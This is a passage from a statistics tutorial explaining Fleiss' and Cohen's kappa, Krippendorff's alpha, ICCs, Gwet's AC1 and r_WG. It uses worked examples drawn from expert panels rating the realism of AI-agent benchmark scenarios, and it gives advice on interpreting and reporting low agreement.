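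Schmidgall and colleagues checked their test scenarios with a design that can measure agreement. Three psychiatrists independently reviewed each scenario against eight criteria, including whether such a patient could plausibly come to a clinic. The researchers reported agreement instead of alpha, using Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and came to 0.93.

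## Fleiss' kappa: agreement on categories beyond chance

Fleiss' kappa, like Gwet's AC1, measures agreement on categories and corrects it for chance. For the example table it is 0.11, the lowest of the four statistics.

### The calculation

Kappa was originally a statistic for one fixed pair of raters. Fleiss extended it to larger groups in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes the motivating example, a study of 30 psychiatric patients. Six psychiatrists, drawn at random from a pool of 43, placed each patient in one of five categories. The six psychiatrists could differ from patient to patient.

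The calculation starts with pairs of raters. If n raters score a scenario, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If nᵢⱼ of them put scenario i in category j, those raters form nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1)/2 agreeing pairs. The share of pairs that agree on scenario i is therefore:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Five raters form ten pairs. On S1, four raters gave a 3, so six of the ten pairs agree, a share of 0.6. On S6, two raters gave a 2 and two gave a 3, so two pairs agree, a share of 0.2.

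| Scenario | Ratings of 1 | Ratings of 2 | Ratings of 3 | Agreeing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| S3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| S4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| S5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| S6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| S8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 19 | 14 | 36 of 80 |

The mean of the eight shares is the observed agreement, Pₒ = 36/80 = 0.450.

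Chance agreement comes from the bottom row. Of the 40 ratings, 17.5% are 1s, 47.5% are 2s and 35% are 3s. Two ratings drawn at random in these proportions would match with probability Pₑ = 0.175² + 0.475² + 0.35² = 0.379. Kappa compares the two:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.450 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379) = 0.11

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, and this panel achieved 11% of it. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts. With five raters, kappa cannot fall below −0.25, the value it takes when every scenario receives the same mix of scores.

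Fleiss also defined a kappa for each category, and the overall kappa is a weighted average of these. In the example table, the category kappas are 0.13 for "not realistic", 0.05 for "realistic" and 0.18 for "highly realistic". The raters agree barely more than chance would predict on which scenarios deserve the middle score. A benchmark builder who saw this in a larger panel should first check how the rating form describes a 2.

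Eight scenarios are too few to estimate kappa precisely. Without S1 it falls to 0.07, and without S6 it rises to 0.17. Leaving out each scenario in turn gives a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could easily be zero. For real panels, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends a bootstrap confidence interval, calculated by recomputing kappa on many random resamples of the data.

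### What "chance" assumes

Chance agreement is how often two raters would give the same rating if, instead of reading a scenario, each drew a slip of paper at random from a bag, copied its number and put it back. In this example, the bag holds 40 slips: seven marked 1, 19 marked 2 and 14 marked 3.

Fleiss' kappa uses as its baseline the agreement expected if each score were drawn at random from all the scores the panel gave, regardless of the scenario. This baseline isn't meant to describe how practitioners rate. It rises when most scores fall in one category, so kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree.

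Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement as if all raters used each category at the same rate. Cohen's kappa, the older statistic for two fixed raters, uses each rater's own rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives both formulas, which differ only in the chance term. For each category, Cohen's kappa multiplies the first rater's share of ratings in that category by the second rater's, while Fleiss' kappa squares the share for the whole panel.

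Rater B never gave a 1 and gave five 3s, while rater C gave three 1s and only one 3. They agreed on two of the eight scenarios, or 25%. Cohen's kappa takes B's generosity and C's strictness as given, so it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own ratings. This gives a chance agreement of 27% and a kappa of −0.02. Fleiss' kappa instead pools their ratings, which raises chance agreement to 37% and lowers kappa to −0.19.

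Xie, Gadepalli and Cheetham (2017), in *Reformulation and Generalisation of the Cohen and Fleiss Kappas*, point out that Fleiss' kappa is not a generalization of Cohen's, contrary to what many researchers believe. In Fleiss's design, "rater 3" can be a different person for each item, so "rater 3" has no consistent personal habits to adjust for. For a fixed panel, Xie and colleagues prefer either of two extensions of Cohen's kappa. Hubert's version averages observed and chance agreement over all pairs of raters and then applies the kappa formula. Light's version calculates Cohen's kappa for each pair and averages the results.

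For the example table, both versions give 0.13, so the choice makes little difference. The kappas for the ten pairs of raters are more informative, ranging from −0.20, for E with either A or C, to 0.57 for B and D. C and D, whose scores correlate at 0.71, have a kappa of only 0.24. D gave the same score as C on four scenarios and one point more on the other four.

Some statisticians object to adjusting for raters' personal habits. If two pairs of raters agree equally often, Cohen's kappa can be higher for the pair whose habits differ more, because that pair is expected to agree less often by chance. Banerjee and colleagues report Hutchinson's complaint that Cohen's kappa mixes differences in habits with differences in how raters order the cases. They also report Zwick's advice to examine the habits before summarizing agreement, which for a realism panel means looking at how often each rater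 used each score. A builder with a fixed panel can defend either kappa but should name the one used. Fleiss' kappa is the natural choice if the raters rotate and every scenario has the same number of ratings.

### Why kappa is lower than ICC(1)

The example table has a kappa of 0.11 and an ICC(1) of 0.26, although both describe single ratings and count differences in rater leniency as error. Most of the gap comes from how they score ratings that are close but not identical. The table below groups the 80 pairs of ratings by how far apart they are.

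| Distance between two ratings | Observed pairs | Pairs expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score | 36 | 30.3 |
| One point apart | 38 | 39.9 |
| Two points apart | 6 | 9.8 |

The raters were one point apart almost as often as chance predicts, but they were two points apart (a 1 against a 3) much less often. ICC(1) is based on squared differences, so having few two-point disagreements raises it. Kappa counts all 44 disagreements equally and compares them with the 49.7 expected by chance, which again gives 1 − 44/49.7 ≈ 0.11.

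Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, counts some disagreements more than others. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of psychiatric diagnosis, where confusing neurosis with psychosis is probably worse than confusing neurosis with a personality disorder. Each kind of disagreement gets a weight, and weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed weighted disagreement divided by the weighted disagreement expected by chance. Cohen's version was for two raters, and Xie and colleagues extend it to Fleiss' kappa.

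Linear weights weight each disagreement by the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 3 counts twice as much as a 2 against a 3. With these weights, the example table's kappa is 1 − 50/59.5 = 0.16. Quadratic weights use the squared distance, so the larger disagreement counts four times as much, and kappa is 1 − 62/79.1 = 0.22.

The effect can be much larger. Xie and colleagues use data in which 14 raters place ten subjects in five categories. Fleiss' kappa for these ratings is 0.21 when the categories are treated only as names. When they are treated as points on a scale, kappa is 0.39 with linear weights and 0.54 with quadratic weights.

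Quadratic weights also connect kappa with the intraclass correlation. Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that Cohen's kappa with these weights can be read as an ICC that treats both subjects and raters as random samples, as ICC(2,1) does. Xie and colleagues show that Fleiss' kappa with quadratic weights exactly equals the ICC obtained by pairing up all the ratings of each subject. This ICC is the 0.22 found earlier by entering every pair of ratings in both orders, slightly below the ICC(1) of 0.26.

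Since the weights can change the result this much, a builder should choose them before seeing the ratings. Quadratic weights are suitable if the builder will average the scores, because the reliability of an average depends on squared differences. If the scores instead lead to three separate actions, such as deleting, revising and keeping a scenario, and every wrong action is equally bad, unweighted kappa is suitable.

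### Krippendorff's alpha

Several of the benchmarks described earlier report Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar in structure to kappa. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. Nominal distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, as in unweighted kappa. Interval distance is the squared difference, as in quadratically weighted kappa. Ordinal distance depends on how many of the panel's ratings lie between the two scores, so it uses their order without assuming that the steps are equal.

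Krippendorff illustrates the choice of distance with four observers and 12 items, where seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.74 with nominal distance, 0.82 with ordinal and 0.85 with interval. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the builder names the distance. Alpha can handle missing ratings because it uses every pair of ratings that exists.

For the example table, alpha is 0.14 with nominal distance and 0.24 with ordinal or interval distance. The match between the last two suggests that assuming equal steps between the three scores makes little difference here.

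Alpha is slightly higher than the corresponding kappa because it calculates chance agreement differently. In the bag example, the first rater does not put the slip back, so the second is slightly less likely to draw the same number. With 40 slips, this raises the unweighted value from 0.11 to 0.14 and the squared-difference value from 0.22 to 0.24. With thousands of ratings, the difference would be negligible.

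PHMForge reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 for realism. This statistic describes single ratings, so its closest counterpart in AssetOpsBench is the ICC(1) of 0.233. Comparing it with AssetOpsBench's Cronbach's alpha of 0.887 would wrongly suggest that the PHMForge experts agreed less.

### With two categories, kappa is almost ICC(1)

When a scale has only two scores, all disagreements are the same size, so Fleiss' kappa and ICC(1) are nearly equal. Suppose the form had asked only whether a scenario is highly realistic, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0. The squared difference between two ratings would be 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so quadratic weights would not change kappa.

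The algebra is short. If a share p of all ratings are "yes", chance disagreement is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the ratings. Observed disagreement is twice MSW, the variance within scenarios. Kappa is therefore:

κ = 1 − MSW / (p(1 − p))

Like ICC(1), Fleiss' kappa estimates the share of the variance that does not come from raters differing on the same scenario. Fleiss, Nee and Landis showed in *Large sample variance of kappa* (1979) that kappa equals ICC(1) except for terms that vanish as the number of subjects grows. Cohen's kappa is similarly related to a different ICC model, according to *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables*.

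If a score of 3 counts as "yes" and the other scores count as "no", p is 0.35 and MSW is 0.1875 in the example table. Kappa is then 1 − 0.1875/0.2275 = 0.18, and ICC(1) for the same yes-or-no data is 0.21. If the same pattern continued over 100 scenarios, kappa and ICC(1) would both be 0.18.

### Kappa describes one rater

Kappa averages agreement over pairs of raters. Adding raters makes the estimate more precise, but it does not make any two raters more likely to agree. With 25 raters like the first five, the example table's kappa would still be about 0.11, although ICC(2) would be 0.90. Kappa should therefore be compared with ICC(1), and a low kappa is consistent with a high ICC(2).

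Published tables often mix the two kinds. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, had three experts assess medical students' interviews with simulated patients. Their results table lists a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 for whether a student's message showed a need for help, and ICC(2,k) values of 0.80 to 0.85 for overall interview scores. These ICC values are for the average of three experts. The paper's text gives the values for one expert as 0.58 to 0.66, which are only a little higher than the kappa.

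The need for help is a yes-or-no judgement on 2,350 messages, so its kappa is nearly equal to an ICC(1), and the Spearman–Brown formula applies. By that formula, the share of three experts who saw a need for help would have a reliability of about 0.79, almost the same as the least reliable of the averaged interview scores.

The next table collects the coefficients for the example table. All of them come from the same 40 ratings.

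| Coefficient | Applies to | Leniency counts as error | How disagreements count | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleiss' kappa | One rater | Yes | All equally | 0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa, Hubert's or Light's version | One rater | Partly | All equally | 0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | One rater | Yes | All equally | 0.14 |
| Fleiss' kappa, linear weights | One rater | Yes | By distance | 0.16 |
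| Fleiss' kappa, quadratic weights | One rater | Yes | By squared distance | 0.22 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | One rater | Yes | By squared distance | 0.24 |
| ICC(1) | One rater | Yes | By squared distance | 0.26 |
| ICC(2,1) | One rater | Yes | By squared distance | 0.27 |
| ICC(3,1) | One rater | No | By squared distance | 0.31 |
| ICC(2) | Average of five | Yes | By squared distance | 0.63 |
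| ICC(2,k) | Average of five | Yes | By squared distance | 0.65 |
| Cronbach's alpha, or ICC(3,k) | Average of five | No | By squared distance | 0.69 |

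## How to interpret a modest kappa

AssetOpsBench reported a kappa of 0.209, a figure many readers would look up in a table of labels. The best-known labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints them beside a later version by Altman.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
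| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Strictly, 0.209 falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair", and rounding makes it "fair".

Landis and Koch called their divisions of kappa into labels such as "slight" and "fair" "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted patients into four grades, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same grade for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients (43%), which gives a kappa of 0.21. The labels don't account for how many categories there are, how common each one is or how kappa weights disagreements. The ratings in the example table,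 for instance, show "slight" agreement with ordinary kappa (0.11) and "fair" agreement with quadratic weights (0.22).

Krippendorff's rule for alpha, a close relative of kappa, is much stricter. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that researchers customarily require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. A value of 0.65 would therefore be too low for Krippendorff even though Landis and Koch would call it "substantial".

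The strict rule comes from content analysis, in which people sort texts or images into categories that researchers then analyse as data. Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, hold that conclusions from such data can be trusted only after the data have been shown to be reliable. If each text gets a single code, any coding error goes straight into the results. A high threshold also makes sense for a benchmark builder who deletes a scenario because one reviewer disliked it, since that decision depends on a single rating. It is needlessly strict for a panel's average, which becomes more reliable as raters are added. The York page takes the more useful view that what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for.

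### The prevalence effect

Two reviewers judged whether the situation in each of 99 CoworkerBench tasks was realistic. Both said yes on 82 tasks, both said no on 3, and they split on 14. They agreed on 85.9% of the tasks, yet Barres and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.22.

The reason is the chance term. Of the 198 answers, 178 were yes, or 89.9%. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes on 80.8% of the tasks and both say no on 1.0%, so they would agree on 81.8%. Kappa is therefore:

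κ = (0.8586 − 0.8184) / (1 − 0.8184) = 0.22

This is the prevalence effect. Kappa falls when nearly all the ratings land in one category, because chance agreement is then high. The reviewers also judged whether each task's expectations of the agent were realistic. Both said yes on 85 tasks, both said no on 2, and they split on 12. Agreement was higher than for the situations, at 87.9%, but kappa was lower, at 0.18, because chance agreement rose to 85.1%.

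The low kappa still reflects some agreement beyond chance. When one reviewer called a situation unrealistic, the other agreed 30% of the time. Chance alone would give 10.1%, the share of all answers that were no. The increase from 10.1% to 30% is 22% of the way to complete agreement, which is what kappa measures here. The reviewers found nearly all the situations realistic, but they rarely agreed on which ones weren't.

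The same reviewers can get very different kappas on different benchmarks. Suppose two reviewers each reject 80% of the unrealistic scenarios and 5% of the realistic ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Share of scenarios that are unrealistic | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 86% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 |

Like ICC(1), kappa falls as the scenarios become more alike, even though the reviewers are equally good in every row.

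One changed answer can also shift kappa a lot when one category is rare. If a single reviewer had changed one answer about the CoworkerBench situations, turning a disagreement into agreement on "no", kappa would have been 0.31. A change from agreement on "no" to disagreement would have lowered it to 0.13.

### Gwet's AC1 and the prevalence-adjusted kappa

Two statistics are common alternatives when kappa is low and agreement is high. The prevalence-adjusted kappa assumes that chance agreement between two categories is always 50%, which makes it twice the observed agreement minus 1. The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps the general form of kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. With K categories, and a share πₖ of all ratings in category k, the chance term is:

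Pₑ = Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

For the CoworkerBench situations, this is 2 × 0.899 × 0.101 = 0.182, compared with 0.818 for kappa's chance term. Barres and colleagues report neither alternative, but both can be calculated from their counts.

| CoworkerBench question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the situation realistic? | 85.9% | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
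| Are the expectations realistic? | 87.9% | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet argues for AC1 on the grounds that kappa calculates chance agreement badly. AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer at random. The argument has some appeal for realism ratings. Reviewers may say yes 90% of the time because most of the scenarios are plainly realistic, and kappa then counts many agreements that came from careful reading as chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, makes an empirical case for AC1 using diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients.

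Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1 also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction. At a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as the categories become more unequal, while kappa falls. For the two invented reviewers above, AC1 would rise from 0.59 when half the scenarios are unrealistic to 0.89 when 2% are, even though the reviewers are no better at telling realistic scenarios from unrealistic ones.

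They also point out that kappa is 0 when two raters' answers are unrelated, but AC1 may not be. If two reviewers said yes at random 89.9% of the time without reading the CoworkerBench tasks, their AC1 would be 0.78 and their prevalence-adjusted kappa 0.64. The real reviewers reached 0.83 and 0.72, so both figures are high mostly because the reviewers said yes so often.

An AC1 can be close to 1 without showing any agreement on the cases that matter. In *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026), three annotators checked 265 replies from simulated patients for contradictions with the patients' records. They found contradictions in 0.75% of the replies, and AC1 was 0.98. Three people who each flagged 0.75% of the replies at random would also get about 0.98. The low rate of contradictions reflects well on the simulator, but the AC1 adds almost no further evidence.

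Landis and Koch's labels don't transfer to AC1 either. Vach and Gerke warn against applying them to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, which adds that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, on a Norwegian register of tonsil surgery, applies the labels to both statistics. Doing the same with CoworkerBench would label the agreement between the reviewers' answers about the situations "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

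A builder with two reviewers and a yes-or-no question should publish the three counts, because a reader can calculate all of these statistics from 82, 3 and 14. AC1 is still a useful diagnostic. If it is far above kappa, most ratings are in one category, but if both are low, the low kappa has another cause.

### Other causes of a low kappa

Won and colleagues had three physicians compare two patient simulators. The physicians read 41 conversations, each with two alternative final replies, and chose the reply that better resembled a real patient's or marked the two as comparable. Fleiss' kappa was only −0.06 and AC1 only 0.06. Won and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the prevalence effect and refer to "substantial raw agreement". Their own figures don't support this, because pairs of physicians agreed on only 29% to 42% of the conversations, and choosing among three answers at random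 would give 33%.

**Raters working outside their specialty** are a better explanation, which the paper also proposes. One physician, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of the 41 cases as comparable, mostly cases from other fields. AC1 rose to 0.48 on the remaining 19. Part of that rise is automatic, because dropping the 22 cases removes every disagreement in which the gastroenterologist chose "comparable" and another physician stated a preference. The other two physicians agreed on 41.5% of all the cases and 42.1% of the 19, so the gastroenterologist's "comparable" ratings don't explain their disagreements. A cleaner check is to ask raters beforehand whether they know the work, then compare agreement among those who say they do with agreement among those who say they don't.

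A builder can detect **vague category boundaries** by merging neighbouring categories and recalculating kappa. According to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, merging tends to raise kappa when mistaken judgements fall next to the true category, and to lower it when they fall in any category regardless of the true one. For Landis and Koch's Winnipeg patients, merging "certain" with "probable" raises kappa from 0.21 to 0.33, and also merging "possible" with "doubtful" raises it to 0.41. The neurologists often agreed on the broad diagnosis but differed on how sure to be.

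In the example table, merging "not realistic" with "realistic" raises kappa from 0.11 to 0.18, while merging "realistic" with "highly realistic" raises it only to 0.13. With eight scenarios, this is only weak evidence that the lower boundary is vaguer. With a larger panel, the builder could use this comparison to decide which anchors to rewrite. The rewritten anchors would need new ratings, because reporting the highest kappa from these mergers would overstate the panel's agreement.

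**Leniency** shows in how often each rater uses each category. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the 149 patients certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist called 44 certain. Some of the disagreement that merging categories removes is therefore a difference in strictness, and better definitions might help with both.

Differences in leniency between raters can also push a statistic below zero. In the mental-health study by Jafari and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203 for how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI system. Alpha was negative because Rater A averaged 3.82 and Rater C averaged 2.13. Two ratings of the same answer always came from different people, so on average they differed more than two ratings picked at random from the whole set, which sometimes came from the same person. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one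 psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low. But ICC(2,1) for the same ratings was 0.087, and it can be positive only if the psychiatrists' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together. Subtracting each rater's mean before comparing scores would have revealed the effect of leniency.

**Camps with different standards** are harder to find, because a difference in standards can look like a difference in leniency. Rater C's low scores reflected a stricter view of what an AI should disclose. In interviews, the psychiatrists also differed more broadly. One looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed the user's cultural context. Interviews can reveal such standards, and comparing agreement within and between groups can show whether raters share them. Jafari and colleagues could not make that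 comparison, because only one rater held each outlook.

Researchers can detect **careless answers** by having raters judge some scenarios twice. Similarly, each CoworkerBench reviewer judged two runs of a task, and they gave the same answer on realism for both runs in 195 of 196 cases. Random clicking would not produce that consistency, so Barres and colleagues can reasonably treat the splits as differences of opinion. However, a reviewer who said yes to everything would also be consistent, and only implausible control scenarios would reveal that. In the mental-health study, the psychiatrists rated each answer once, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement came from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings.

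### Testing the claim that realism is subjective

Builders can defend a low kappa by saying that realism is subjective, so practitioners were bound to disagree. They can test this claim about the raters. If a request is routine at one site and unheard of at another, raters from the same site should agree more often than raters from different sites. The same goes for raters' roles.

Suppose that A and C in the example table plan maintenance from an office, while B, D and E work on the machines. Pairs of raters with the same role gave the same score 59% of the time, and mixed pairs 35% of the time. Five raters are too few to establish whether this gap is related to role. There are ten ways to divide them into a pair and a trio, and the division by role has the largest gap, but this would happen one time in ten even if role had nothing to do with the ratings. Ten raters, five in each role, could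 be divided in 126 ways, so it would be much more convincing if the division by role again had the largest gap.

The builder has to record the roles before looking at the ratings. Otherwise the builder could easily find two people who disagreed with the rest and then think of something they have in common.

If disagreement follows role or site, the defence holds, but the builder has to change the claim, for example to say that the scenarios are realistic to machine operators and less so to planners. If there is no such pattern, the raters may still have stable personal views, but the same kappa would also result if they understood a poorly defined question differently. Rewriting the question and having a similar panel rate a new sample can help separate these explanations. A clear rise in agreement would suggest that the question was the problem.

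Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkillAudit*, show how hard it can be to tell without such a test. Two experts sorted 75 "skills", reusable packages of instructions for medical research agents, into four levels from "reject" to "production ready". They chose the same level for 28 skills (37.3%) and were at most one level apart on 74.7%. Weighted kappa was 0.27. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to the "inherent subjectivity" of judging such complex skills and partly to the lack of a calibration session and of example skills for each level. Examples can fix an unclear scale but not a real difference of opinion, so the two causes need different remedies.

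A third possibility is that a change of rater lowered agreement. "Expert 1" was two people, one who rated the first 45 skills and a colleague who rated the other 30. Judging by the numbering of the published examples, those 30 are the skills for academic writing and a miscellaneous group. The experts' levels needed adjudication for 28 of the 30, compared with 20 of the first 45. Writing may be more subjective than designing a protocol, but the colleague may also have been unusually strict or lenient. The format of the experts' rating files changed at the same point, which makes the cause harder to identify. If both people had rated a common set of skills, Hou and colleagues could have separated the effect of the rater from the effect of the subject.

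The mental-health study provides stronger evidence of real differences of opinion. Besides the interview evidence, it reports more disagreement about answers on suicidal thoughts than about answers on ADHD (scores deviated from their mean by an average of 0.60 and 0.46 points, respectively). Jafari and colleagues note that professional guidance is less prescriptive for ADHD, so if unclear standards were the main cause of disagreement, one would expect more of it about ADHD. However, the evidence comes from only three psychiatrists, who explained their standards after they had finished rating, so it can't show whether other psychiatrists would disagree in the same way.

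### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers think that averaging ratings destroys the information in raters' disagreement. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work in which people disagreed about the meaning of a sentence because the sentence was ambiguous. They argue that averaging ratings from experts with different principles is a policy choice, since it creates a standard that none of the experts hold. They also doubt that longer discussion would help, because it might only teach the experts to conform. They propose asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping the ratings separate by approach, and giving extra human oversight to the items that divide the experts most.

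For a realism panel, this means publishing each rater's scores, role and type of site. A company that wants an agent for machine operators could then use the operators' ratings of each scenario and ignore a low average caused by planners' scores. The builder still has to decide which scenarios to keep, but can decide separately for each intended use.

Disagreement is also useful for finding faults. In CoworkerBench, 17 situations drew doubts about their realism from at least one of two reviewers. A single reviewer per task would have questioned ten on average. If the reviewers had agreed perfectly, the second would have found nothing new. Barres and colleagues give the low agreement on "no" as their reason for using two reviewers per task, and they fixed the problems that either one raised. When the aim is to repair scenarios, a low kappa is a reason to use more reviewers, provided they explain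 their objections.

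## From reliable ratings to realistic scenarios

A panel can agree closely, or rank the scenarios very reliably, and still find all of them unrealistic. Adding the same amount to every score leaves alpha, both ICCs and kappa unchanged, so none of them shows how high the scores are. Suppose the example table's scale had run from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning "realistic", and the five raters had given the same scores as in the table. Alpha would still be 0.69, ICC(1) 0.26, ICC(2) 0.63 and Fleiss' kappa 0.11, but all 40 ratings would be below "realistic". With 25 such raters, ICC(2) would be 0.90, and the builder could rank the scenarios quite reliably by their mean scores, even though the raters found all of them unrealistic.

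### When every scenario is realistic

The opposite case is more awkward for a builder who has written realistic scenarios. Suppose five raters score ten scenarios, and each scenario gets four 3s and one 2. All 50 ratings are "realistic" or better, and the average is 2.8 out of 3.

Every scenario has the same mean, so the mean square between scenarios is 0. The variance within each scenario is 0.2. This gives:

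ICC(1) = (0 − 0.2) / (0 + 4 × 0.2) = −0.25

For kappa, six of the ten pairs of raters agree on each scenario, so observed agreement is 0.60. Since 80% of all the ratings are 3s and 20% are 2s, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68:

κ = (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25

With five raters, neither statistic can be any lower. ICC(2) and Cronbach's alpha are undefined for this table because their formulas divide by the variance of the scenario means or totals, which is 0.

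If each scenario had received four 1s and one 2 instead, ICC(1) and kappa would again be −0.25, so neither coefficient shows whether practitioners found the scenarios realistic.

In real panels, dissenting ratings are seldom spread so evenly. If the ten 2s had fallen at random among the 50 ratings, some scenarios would have had none and others two or three, and both statistics would usually be close to 0. That is still very poor reliability by any table of labels, even though the scenarios would be just as realistic.

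### Reporting the level

The simplest answers to the builder's question are the mean rating and the share of raters who called a scenario realistic. In the example table, a rating of 2 or 3 counts as "realistic". The last column is an index of agreement, explained below.

| Scenario | Mean | 95% interval for the mean | Rated realistic | r_WG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.0 | 5 of 5 | 0.70 |
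| S2 | 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.0 | 5 of 5 | 0.70 |
| S3 | 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 5 of 5 | 0.70 |
| S4 | 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 5 of 5 | 0.70 |
| S5 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 4 of 5 | 0.25 |
| S6 | 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| S7 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.2 | 3 of 5 | 0.55 |
| S8 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.2 | 2 of 5 | 0 |

The intervals for the means use the standard error of 0.28 found earlier. Shares from five raters are even less certain. Five approvals out of five are compatible with as few as 48% of all practitioners approving, and two out of five are compatible with anything from 5% to 85%.

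Over the whole table, the mean is 2.175 and the share rated realistic is 82.5%. Treating the 40 ratings as independent gives an interval of 1.95 to 2.40 for the mean. This is too narrow because the ratings come from only eight scenarios and five raters, and a different set of either would shift many ratings at once. Allowing for variation in both scenarios and raters widens the interval to about 1.7 to 2.6.

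A mean can hide a large minority of lower ratings, so it helps to report the share of high ratings as well. The professionals gave CoworkerBench an average of 3.8 out of 5. Barres and colleagues report that 172 of the 254 workdays got a 4 or a 5, which leaves about a third with a 3 or less. Reviewers called a CoworkerBench situation realistic in 90% of reviews, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 95% when the task is the unit. That share and its interval are much more useful to someone choosing a benchmark than the kappa of 0.22 from the same answers.

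### Agreement on a single scenario

A builder may also want to know how far raters agreed on one particular scenario. James, Demaree and Wolf introduced an index for this in 1984, the within-group agreement index r_WG. It compares s², the variance of the ratings that a scenario received, with the variance expected from raters who choose every score equally often:

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²ᵤ, where σ²ᵤ = (A² − 1) / 12

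A is the number of points on the scale. For three points, σ²ᵤ is 8/12, or 0.667. S1's ratings have a variance of 0.2, which gives 1 − 0.2/0.667 = 0.70. S8's ratings have a variance of 0.8, more than random scoring would produce, so the formula gives −0.20. By convention, researchers report this as 0. *Context matters*, a study of working climate in teams, describes a variant that keeps the negative values.

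Researchers often look for at least 0.70, a threshold that *Instrument for stress-related job analysis for hospital physicians* traces to James. It is not very demanding with five raters and three possible scores, because raters scoring at random would reach it on about 9% of scenarios.

Because r_WG is calculated separately for each scenario, it doesn't depend on differences between scenarios. In the extreme case above, it is 0.70 for all ten. But it doesn't measure the level of the ratings. Four 1s and a 2 also give 0.70, as do S1 and S3, whose means differ by 0.6 points.

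The main objection to r_WG is that its baseline is uniform, but people who rate carelessly or politely don't use every score equally often. Suppose such raters gave 10% 1s, 40% 2s and 50% 3s. The expected variance would fall from 0.667 to 0.44, and S1's r_WG would fall from 0.70 to 0.55, although its ratings are the same.

The baseline also explains how the ratings in the extreme case can have an r_WG of 0.70 and a kappa of −0.25. If the baseline is the panel's own mix of 80% 3s and 20% 2s, the expected variance is 0.16, and r_WG becomes 1 − 0.2/0.16 = −0.25. The raters agree well compared with people who pick among all three scores at random, but poorly compared with people who pick at random but choose a 3 80% of the time and a 2 otherwise.

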